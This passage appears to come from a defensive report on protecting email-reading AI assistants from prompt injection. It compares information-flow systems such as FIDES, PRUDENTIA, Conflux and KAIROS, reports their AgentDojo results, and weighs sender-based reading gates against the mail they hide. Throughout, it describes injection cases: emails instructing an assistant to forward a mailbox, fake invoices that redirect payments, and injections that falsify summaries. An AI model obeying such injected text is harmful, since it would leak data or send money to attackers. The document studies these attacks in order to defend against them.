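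Reading trusted mail afterwards does not lift the restriction. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for their own system of labels. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the restriction lasts until the software discards the session's context. The agent cannot escape it by asking for a new session, and any helper agents the agent starts are restricted too. The restriction must also carry over to saved notes. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives a stored memory the lowest authority of anything that went into it, so an assistant cannot make a stranger's text trusted by saving it and reading it back later.

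Splitting up the work can reduce the damage. If the assistant handles the ten messages in ten separate sessions, on average seven of them stay unrestricted. This works only if the task can be divided and the sessions share no memory. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that the order of work also matters. If the user wants the assistant to send a weekly report and go through new enquiries, it should send the report first.

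### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), tries to avoid restricting the session in the first place. It is based partly on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

When the assistant fetches an email, FIDES stores the untrusted parts, such as the body, in variables. The planning model receives only the variables' names. It can pass a name to a tool, and the software fills in the text when the tool runs. The model can therefore forward three emails to a colleague without reading any of them.

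When a task requires a model to understand the text, the planner sends the variable and a question to the second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, also labelled untrusted. The planner can read a variable directly, but its context then becomes untrusted.

Two policies limit what the assistant may do:

- **Trusted action.** The planner must have decided on a consequential action, such as a payment, in a trusted context.
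- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who receives the data must already be allowed to read it. For an email, FIDES infers the permitted readers from the sender and recipient addresses.

In the version Costa and colleagues tested, the assistant could send an email if it met either condition, but an email with an untrusted link had to meet the first. So the assistant could read Dana's email and still answer her with information from the same thread. It could delete mail or send money only in a trusted context.

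In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to read the top three emails, check for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. FIDES handles it like this:

1. The software fetches the emails and puts their contents in a variable.
2. The planner asks the second model whether the variable contains a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be either "true" or "false".
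3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If it is "true", the planner asks the second model to extract the details of the meeting. They go into another variable, which the planner does not open.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable, and the software fills in the details.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send anything, and the planner receives only "true" or "false" from it.

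Strictly speaking, step 5 still breaks the first policy, because the planner's decision depends on an answer taken from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues propose a looser policy for such cases, since a single true-or-false answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That seems reasonable, but a stranger can still get a meeting added to the user's calendar and choose its time and participants.

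The protection this separation gives depends on what passes between the two models. In a scheduling design from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the agent that reads the email thread passes on only a list of suggested meeting times, which has no room for new instructions. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a reading agent that cannot send email and a second agent that never sees the original messages. The second agent still receives a list of action items and a summary of the body, and the summary has room for new instructions.

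### What the office tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat settings. AgentDojo does not label data as trusted or untrusted, so they chose the labels themselves.

They note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses with DMARC, which could justify trusting some email. To set a clear baseline, however, they labelled a field untrusted everywhere if any of AgentDojo's test attacks used it. Some attacks used email bodies, so they treated every email body as untrusted, even one from a colleague.

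The table shows the share of office tasks that the assistant completed when nobody attacked it. The basic agent has a single model that reads everything. Under enforcement, software blocks any action that the policies forbid.

| Agent and model | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Basic agent, o1 | 70.0% | 48.0% |
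| FIDES, o1 | 77.5% | 64.5% |

With GPT-4o, enforcement halved the basic agent's completion rate but lowered FIDES's by only 4.5 percentage points. FIDES started from a lower rate because GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables or failed to use the second model properly. The reasoning model o1 handled them better.

Without enforcement, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent across all four settings, compared with 21 against FIDES. With enforcement, no attack that broke the policy succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded a few successes, which Costa and colleagues attribute to requests that were blocked but still counted, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. They used one standard type of attack and did not adapt it to FIDES. This limitation matters less than it would for a classifier, because the policy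 check does not depend on how the attacker words the email.

These results measure how distrusting all email bodies affects task completion, not the effect of a sender gate, which would trust some of them. A gate would probably let the assistant complete more tasks, but a message from a compromised account could then enter the planner's context as trusted text. A gate might have helped with one of the failed office tasks, in which the user wanted a password reset link from the mailbox. The assistant could not return the right link because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

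The office tasks may also make FIDES look better than it would in a real mailbox. Only 5% of them required the assistant to read something before it could decide what to do next, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. With the policy enforced, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the unrestricted basic agent completed 98.8%. Many of those tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. "Deal with the requests in my inbox" is the same kind of task. The tested version also lacked the forced true-or-false answers from the meeting example, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

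### Approving a message instead of each action

When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask the user for approval, but this may require many approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026), from largely the same Microsoft team, presents PRUDENTIA, a system that tries to reduce them. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid actions the software would block. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list what it will do next.

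The planner can also ask the user to endorse a whole email, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each action separately. Endorsing the email first reduces this to one approval.

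With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. A basic agent with label checks completed 35.5%, and one that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. The improvement over FIDES must come from better planning, since an endorsement counts as human help.

The effect on approvals is clearer in tests with another model, o4-mini, where the user could approve as many requests as necessary. PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks with an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8.

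No real users took part, so Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the harmless requests and stop the harmful ones. They acknowledge that people who see frequent prompts may start approving them without looking, and that an attacker might influence what a prompt displays. Showing fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but each endorsement then covers more. If the email has an eleventh task in invisible text, the user's endorsement makes that task trusted too. Someone approving each action separately could at least notice the extra one.

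APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, uses narrower approvals. Each covers one exact request and changes no labels, so it gives the assistant no further permissions. This is safer but brings back the ten prompts. A company could combine the two by accepting endorsements for routine tasks and requiring separate approval for payments. The endorsement prompt should show the sender's full address, the authentication result and all the text the model will receive, including anything the mail program hides.

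A user who puts Dana on an approved-sender list, so that her mail is fully trusted, endorses in advance every email she will ever send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against making authentication sufficient for trust, but allows that an authenticated source could justify a more permissive policy with a limited scope. For example, Dana's verified address might be enough for the assistant to add a delivery date to the calendar, but not to change Millbrook's bank details.

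### Lowering privileges to match the sender's

Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, keeps a list of everyone whose text has influenced an action. The action can go ahead only if everyone on the list is allowed to perform it under the organisation's existing access rules. This is less crude than dividing the people who write to a company into "trusted" and "untrusted".

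If *X* is the set of people who influenced the action, then:

permitted(*X*) = the actions that every person in *X* may perform

Adding someone to *X* can remove permitted actions but never add any. If the author of some text is unknown, the software refuses the action.

In one example, Ava asks an assistant to create a calendar event, which she is allowed to do. If the assistant has also read a document by an outsider, the outsider joins the list. The outsider has no right to create the event, so the software refuses without having to work out whether the document contained a prompt injection.

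This would be an improvement for internal mail. Microsoft's Purview rule would treat the contractor with a buyer.example account as internal. Under this approach, after reading the contractor's email, the chief executive's assistant could do only what both the contractor and the chief executive were allowed to do. Someone who hijacked the contractor's account could not use the assistant to gain the chief executive's powers, at least for actions that the access rules cover.

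Outside mail would benefit much less. Dana and a stranger probably both have no permissions in the customer's systems, so an email from either would block the same actions. For Dana's email to block fewer actions, the customer would first have to give Dana some permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a way for users to delegate specific permissions to others, but the current software does not allow it.

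Their proof assumes an accurate record of who wrote everything the model reads. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the software records only Ava as its author, the record omits the attacker. The same would happen if Dana pasted a stranger's paragraph into her email. The proof does not cover sending messages, for which Conflux has separate rules on disclosure and consent. It also does not show that an action's recipient or amount is safe. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give no figures for how many useful tasks an assistant could still complete, and their AgentDojo runs only read data, so nobody knows how restrictive the rule would be in practice.

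Other systems give the developer more say in what to trust. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) derives its plan from the user's request, and its software checks each tool call against policies the developer writes. Prompt Flow Integrity has a policy on which data to trust and asks the user to authorise risky uses of the rest. A developer could base either system's policies on authenticated senders, provided the software recorded each email's sender along with its text.

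A temporary sender rule can also come from the task. In a demonstration in *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025), a user asks an agent to register for an app, which requires a code sent by email. The software gives the agent a short-lived policy that lets it read mail only from the app's expected domain and does not let it send any. The verification email contains an attacker's instruction to forward it. The sender rule lets the agent read the email, and the agent tries to obey, but the software blocks it from sending.

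### Checking only what steers an action

Labelling the whole context can block harmless work. For example, an email summary has to contain information from the email, which is usually fine if the user chose the recipient. The KAIROS monitor (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, *KAIROS*, 2026) therefore checks only the values that steer an action, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run. These must come from sources that the operator has declared trusted. If the user names a web address, the assistant can send a request to it, provided the request contains no sensitive data. If the address came from an email, KAIROS refers the request to a separate model, which decides whether it fits the user's task. KAIROS can hold some actions while the assistant keeps working, so that model can also see what the assistant tried to do next.

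Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |

A strict version of KAIROS that refused everything its policy could not approve completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, while the attack success rate stayed about the same. Letting a model judge the doubtful cases therefore allowed KAIROS to complete many more harmless tasks without a measurable increase in successful attacks.

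But the model that makes these decisions also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. In a separate benchmark, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded. These were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model treated that as permission to carry out the document's instructions. An inbox assistant would have the same problem if its user told it to follow all the instructions in Dana's email.

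CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, its plan cannot depend on what the assistant finds along the way. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) avoid this limit in *Language-Based Agent Control* by having the agent write a new short program after seeing each result. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it contains operations it is not allowed to perform. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

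### What false information can still do

An attacker may only need to change the details of an action the user requested. Suppose the user says, "Pay the bill in Millbrook's latest email", and the latest email is a fake invoice with the attacker's account number. The user has authorised a payment, so the planner is in a trusted context when it decides to pay. The second model extracts the account number into a variable, which the planner passes to the payment tool without reading. The policy that Costa and colleagues tested would allow this, because for payments it checked the decision but not the labels on the details.

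A stricter policy could also require the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the company's supplier records. KAIROS would probably send this payment to its deciding model, since the account number determines where the money goes. That model might still approve it, because the user did ask for the bill to be paid.

Kravchenko and colleagues let a temporary copy of the agent read untrusted text and return only an answer from a fixed list, but they point out that the copy can still choose a false answer. If the list is "urgent" and "not urgent", a stranger may be able to get an advertisement marked "urgent". If the copy reads several emails together, the stranger may also be able to get Dana's warning about a hijacked account marked "not urgent".

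Summaries are harder to protect. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the second model to produce an empty summary. FIDES does not prevent attacks that change only the text of an answer, and Hempel and colleagues leave harm from the agent's answers out of scope. The fake priority task that Barracuda found in an invoice email could therefore get past both systems.

A reading gate would prevent this if it kept out the stranger's email, which is its main advantage over an action gate. An assistant that reads everything can at least summarise each email separately, so that one sender's text cannot alter the summary of another's. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the user which text has an untrusted label. The software could also show, beside each summary, a link to the original message and the sender's full address, taken from the mail server's record rather than from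 the model. A user who sees a request to change Millbrook's bank details beside an address at mil1brook.example might then notice the "1" in place of an "l".

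## What is lost when unknown senders are ignored

A reading gate that keeps hostile text out of summaries also keeps out genuine enquiries, receipts and job applications. Gating makes sense only if that mail is worth less than the harm the gate prevents. Nobody appears to have measured this tradeoff for an inbox assistant. The closest evidence comes from studies of what mail people receive and from older spam filters that delivered mail only from known senders.

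### What fills a mailbox

Most mail in personal mailboxes comes from machines. In *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?* (2016, first presented in 2014), Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues analysed more than 500 billion messages that Yahoo Mail users received over six months. They found that 90% were automatic mail other than spam, such as receipts, newsletters and notices from social networks.

Newer figures are similar. Kang, Shang and Langlois (2021), in *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category*, report that people wrote 5% of a random sample of Yahoo mail and machines wrote 67%, with the rest unclear. *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox* covers mail that the web-hosting company Hostinger handled in January 2026. Just under 30% of delivered mail came from personal email accounts and small senders, the two groups in which a person usually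 types the message. The share written by people is probably lower, because small senders also send order confirmations.

However, mail volume is a poor guide to what users need. Grbovic and colleagues also had editors sort 2,500 common search queries into the same categories as the mail.

| Category | Share of mail | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.7% | 25.1% |
| Shopping | 22.3% | 22.7% |
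| Financial | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| Travel | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Career | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Social networks | 33.5% | 2.7% |

Searches are a reasonable stand-in for the questions people would ask an assistant. Mail from people had a share of searches about five times its share of all mail. The real figure may be higher because the researchers protected privacy by leaving out queries that only one user had typed, which probably removed many personal names. By contrast, an assistant could ignore social-network notices, which were a third of all mail, and hardly anyone would notice.

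About 41% of searches were for shopping, financial or travel mail. A filter that allows only senders the user has written to would hide nearly all of this mail, since few people write to a shop's no-reply address.

Work mailboxes are different, as Grbovic and colleagues warn. IT Business Edge's *Exploring the Average Employee's Inbox* reports an old survey by the email company Mimecast, in which IT departments put internal mail at 63% of the total. Server logs from a company with more than 100,000 employees suggest a lower share. In *Email Information Flow in Large-Scale Enterprises*, Karagiannis and Vojnovic (2008) counted 31 million internal exchanges and 75 million receipts of all kinds there over ten days in 2007, so internal mail made up roughly 41% if the two counts are comparable.

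A short list of contacts covers less than users might expect. In the same logs, the median employee wrote to 25 people in those ten days and heard from 50, although for half the employees, ten correspondents accounted for more than 60% of the mail they sent. The three outside domains that sent the most mail were public email providers, which a gate cannot safely approve as a whole.

### Filters that admitted only known senders

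None of these studies counted first-time senders. *Re* (Garriss, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) came closer. It describes Reliable Email, a system that delivers mail from a user's contacts without passing it through the spam filter, and tests the idea on a month of mail at a company with over 80,000 employees and a week of mail at New York University.

The contact lists were simulated because no real ones were available. The simulation used the loosest definition of a known contact, under which two people became each other's contacts as soon as a non-spam message passed between them.

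Even so, direct contacts sent only about 65% of the company's non-spam mail and a little over half of the university's. The company's records contained almost no internal mail, so about a third of its outside mail came from apparent strangers. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because the simulation began with empty lists, so even a supplier the company had used for ten years counted as a stranger until its first message of the month.

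Garriss and colleagues then accepted strangers who were already contacts of one of the recipient's contacts. This raised the totals to almost 75% at the company and just over 60% at the university, and recognised 26% and 13% of first messages respectively. An assistant could use the same rule to accept email from Dana's replacement at Millbrook because a colleague already deals with her. But an attacker would need only one careless employee to accept them. In the company simulation every employee trusted every other, so a sender whom one employee accepted could reach them all.

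Two later studies observed people using such filters. Erickson, Casado and McKeown (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Whitelisting*, ran a service called DOEmail for two years with more than 120 users. DOEmail sent unknown senders a form to show that they were human and gave them three weeks to respond, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Stanford student develops free anti-spam program* (2008). Almost no spam got through, and the service misclassified less than 1% of legitimate mail.

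Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, studied a commercial filter of this kind that protected 19,426 accounts at 47 companies. They worked inside the firm that sold it. Unknown senders had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, and users received a daily digest of the messages still waiting. Writing to someone also added that person to the user's list.

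Addresses already on users' lists sent 94% of the mail that reached their inboxes. The filter held the other 6% before delivering it, but released half of that within 30 minutes, and only 0.6% of inbox mail arrived more than a day late. Keeping the lists up to date took little work, because each user's list gained an average of 0.3 entries a day, many of them added automatically.

The 94% is higher than the simulation's 65% partly because these lists had longer to fill, and partly because it leaves out every genuine message that nobody released. For example, a shop's computer can't solve a CAPTCHA, so its receipt stayed hidden unless the user spotted it in the digest. The share of wanted mail that comes from known senders is probably between the two figures, and it will vary widely between companies.

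Wrongly hiding a message from an assistant does less harm than wrongly blocking it with a challenge-response spam filter, because the user can still open it. But if the assistant's gate also asks unknown senders to solve a puzzle, it gives weaker protection than the spam filter does. Spammers send millions of messages and rarely read replies, whereas someone attacking one company's assistant can reply with the solution. Isacenkova and Balzarotti call challenge-response filters "ineffective by design" against targeted attacks.

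### One inbox of 100 messages

Suppose a purchasing manager at buyer.example receives the following 100 messages. The numbers are invented, but the share of internal messages is between the two estimates for work mail.

- 45 from colleagues
- 15 from outside people the manager has written to, such as Dana
- 5 from outside people who have written before but never got an answer
- 5 from people writing for the first time
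- 24 from automated services that have written before
- 6 from automated services writing for the first time

All the messages are genuine and pass authentication. The approved-sender list in the table covers the company's own domain, outside contacts who sent 12 of the messages, and services that sent 16.

| What the gate admits | Messages the assistant can read | Hidden messages from people | Hidden messages from services |
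|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mail only | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Internal mail and anyone the manager has written to | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Approved-sender list | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| Internal mail and anyone who has written before | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Any authenticated sender | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone, with an action gate | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rules that hide the least mail from the assistant are also the easiest to get past. The approved-sender list does comparatively well because someone has added the courier and the bank by hand, whereas a rule based on whom the user has corresponded with would leave them out.

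A personal mailbox has no mail from colleagues to raise the share from known senders. With Hostinger's mix of mail, a gate that admitted only people the user had written to would let the assistant read at most 30 of every 100 messages, and fewer if some of the people who sent those 30 were strangers.

### When hiding a message pays

Hiding a message from the assistant is worthwhile if the expected harm from reading it is greater than the benefit:

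attack frequency × success rate × loss > value of having the assistant read the message

Suppose one in 10,000 of the hidden messages is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs $50,000. The expected harm is then $0.25 per hidden message. These inputs are illustrative. Microsoft's count of injection attempts, for example, does not include the share of mail that contained them.

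The value on the right is mostly the time the assistant saves, because the manager can still read the message without it. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, $0.25 buys 15 seconds. A gate would therefore be worthwhile if the assistant saved less than 15 seconds, on average, on each message the gate hides from it.

Only attacks among the hidden messages count here. An attack from Dana's hijacked account gets in with or without the gate. If a company knows only how often attacks reach the mailbox as a whole, it has to adjust the calculation:

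break-even value = (share of attacks hidden ÷ share of mail hidden) × attack frequency × success rate × loss

Take the gate that hides 40 of the manager's 100 messages, and suppose that one in 10,000 of all incoming messages is an attack.

| Share of attacks the gate hides | Break-even value per hidden message |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.63 |
| 80% | $0.50 |
| 40% | $0.25 |
| 20% | $0.13 |

A gate that hides 40% of the mail and 40% of the attacks does no better than one that hides messages at random. A new gate might start near the top of the table and move down as attackers learn to get a reply before they attack, or to use hijacked accounts.

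A reading gate is also worth less when other defences are in place. If an action gate cut the 5% in the first example as sharply as KAIROS cut attacks on AgentDojo, the expected harm would drop from $0.25 to about 1.4 cents per message. Most useful messages are worth more than that, so a company with a good action gate has much less reason to hide mail as well, except to prevent harm that an action gate doesn't, such as a false summary.

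Averages can mislead about both the gains and the losses from reading strangers' email. One stranger's email in a thousand might be a large order that the manager would have overlooked without the assistant. The $50,000 loss might also put a small company out of business, in which case the company should give that loss more weight than the formula does.

### An executive, a recruiter and a support desk

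The table applies the first formula to three jobs, again with invented inputs. The success rate is 5% for all three, and the attack frequency refers to mail from strangers. The last column converts the result into working time at $300, $60 and $30 an hour.

| Job | Attack frequency | Loss per successful attack | Break-even value | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 1 in 5,000 | $500,000 | $5.00 | 1 minute |
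| Recruiter | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $0.25 | 15 seconds |
| Support desk | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.025 | 3 seconds |

Executives have the strongest case for blocking an AI assistant from reading email from unknown senders. The assistant can open board papers and salary records, and many strangers who write to executives want to sell something. The assistant would probably save an executive less than a minute by reading each of those sales emails. The case could be weaker for the head of a small firm who personally handles new customers.

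For a recruiter, nearly every applicant is a first-time sender, and reading an application takes far longer than 15 seconds. A gate that ignores unknown senders would stop the assistant from doing the work the recruiter wants help with. It would be better to have a separate assistant read the applications, with no access to the recruiter's other mail or the company's files, to limit the damage a malicious application could do.

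A support desk can hardly use a reading gate, because nearly all its customers are strangers. Attackers also have good reason to write to it, so the table gives it the highest assumed attack frequency. The $500 loss is for a desk whose software caps refunds at that amount and shows account details only to customers who have signed in. If the assistant could open every customer's account after reading an email, the loss might be thousands of times greater, and the company would need to fix that access before considering limits on senders.

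These differences are a reason not to use one setting for a whole company. Limiting the Purview rule to executives' accounts, as Office 365 for IT Pros suggests, fits the calculation reasonably well, but the recruiter and the support desk would still need some other protection.

### Incomplete answers

The calculation so far assumes that the user knows which messages the assistant has skipped and reads them unaided, but often the user won't know. Suppose the purchasing manager asks, "Has anyone complained about the March delivery?" The only complaint came from a new customer, whose email the assistant skipped, so it answers no. That answer gives the manager a reason not to look for the complaint, which is still in the inbox.

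Reading only some of the relevant emails can be worse than reading none. If Dana is on holiday and an unlisted colleague at Millbrook sends a corrected price, the assistant will find Dana's earlier email and quote the old price as current.

In *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail*, Agarwal, Joseph and Padmanabhan (2006) define silent loss as email loss that neither the sender nor the recipient learns about. They measured a rate of 0.71% to 0.91% over three months and considered that high enough to justify building a system to fix it. In the manager's inbox, the gates based on internal mail or earlier correspondence keep the assistant from seeing 11% to 55% of messages. Hiding a message from the assistant is less serious than losing it, but the sender gets no warning and the user may not get one either.

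The older filters handled this better because they told the sender that the message was waiting and listed it in the user's digest. If Copilot's general notice about excluded content appears under most answers, people will probably learn to ignore it, as they do banners on external mail.

A notice specific to the manager's question would be more useful. Ordinary search software could check the hidden messages for words from the question and display "2 messages from unlisted senders also match", with a link to them. The model would never receive their text. A stranger could raise the count by filling an email with likely search words, but this would achieve little beyond getting the manager to open an email.

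### Partial access for unknown senders

A company can also give the assistant limited use of strangers' mail. The simplest way is a queue in which the user approves messages before the assistant reads them. The daily digest at the 47 companies was such a queue. The filter held about 4.3 million messages for a response, and users approved 55,850 from the digest, or one in 77. Most of the rest were presumably spam, so an assistant behind a modern spam filter should have much less spam in its queue.

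Delay is harder to avoid. Messages that users approved from the digest had typically waited between four hours and three days. That is too long a wait for a summary of the morning's mail, though it may be acceptable for adding a new supplier to the assistant's sources. Approval should also apply to only one message unless the user chooses to trust the sender in future, whereas the old filters put a sender on the list permanently after one solved puzzle.

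Another option is to have a separate model without tools, like the second model in FIDES, summarise each stranger's message. This model sees no other mail, and the software removes links and images from the summary. The user sees the summary beside the sender's full address, but the main assistant never receives it. An attacker can still write an email that causes the model to summarise it falsely, but this does limited harm if the user opens the original before acting.

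The drawback is that the main assistant cannot combine the stranger's information with anything else, such as by comparing a new supplier's quote with Dana's. To allow that comparison, the software could let the separate model pass on only a price and a delivery date as plain numbers, though these might be false, as in any quote.

Even if the assistant sees only the sender and subject of a stranger's email, it can still be exposed to prompt injection, because the stranger writes both the display name and the subject line. Ordinary code can safely list the display name and subject line for the user, but if the model needs to know about the message, the software should give it only a date and a category from a fixed list.

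Yahoo's classifier shows that software can sort mail from new senders into such categories. The version that Kang and colleagues built classifies each message from its content and sender details, without needing earlier mail. In their tests, 96.0% of its positive classifications were correct. A gate could use a similar program to put likely personal enquiries at the top of the approval queue and newsletters at the bottom. It should not treat the result as a sign that a sender can be trusted, because one part of the classifier was trained on messages that greet the recipient by name, and an attacker can also write such a greeting.

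The last option is to apply the reading gate only to sensitive tasks. When the manager asks for a summary of new enquiries, the assistant could read all mail, as long as it cannot open other files or send anything during that task. When the manager asks it to prepare a payment or search the finance folder, it would read only mail from internal and approved senders. This keeps strangers' text away from valuable data while still letting the assistant do the tasks that most need strangers' mail.

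The hard part is deciding which tasks are sensitive. An ordinary work question was enough to trigger EchoLeak, so the software must treat any question that searches company files as sensitive, which covers much of what people ask Copilot. Users could add particular outside messages to such a question, and they would see the notice when hidden mail matched it. After they add a message, an action gate should stop the assistant from sending anything out until the task is over.
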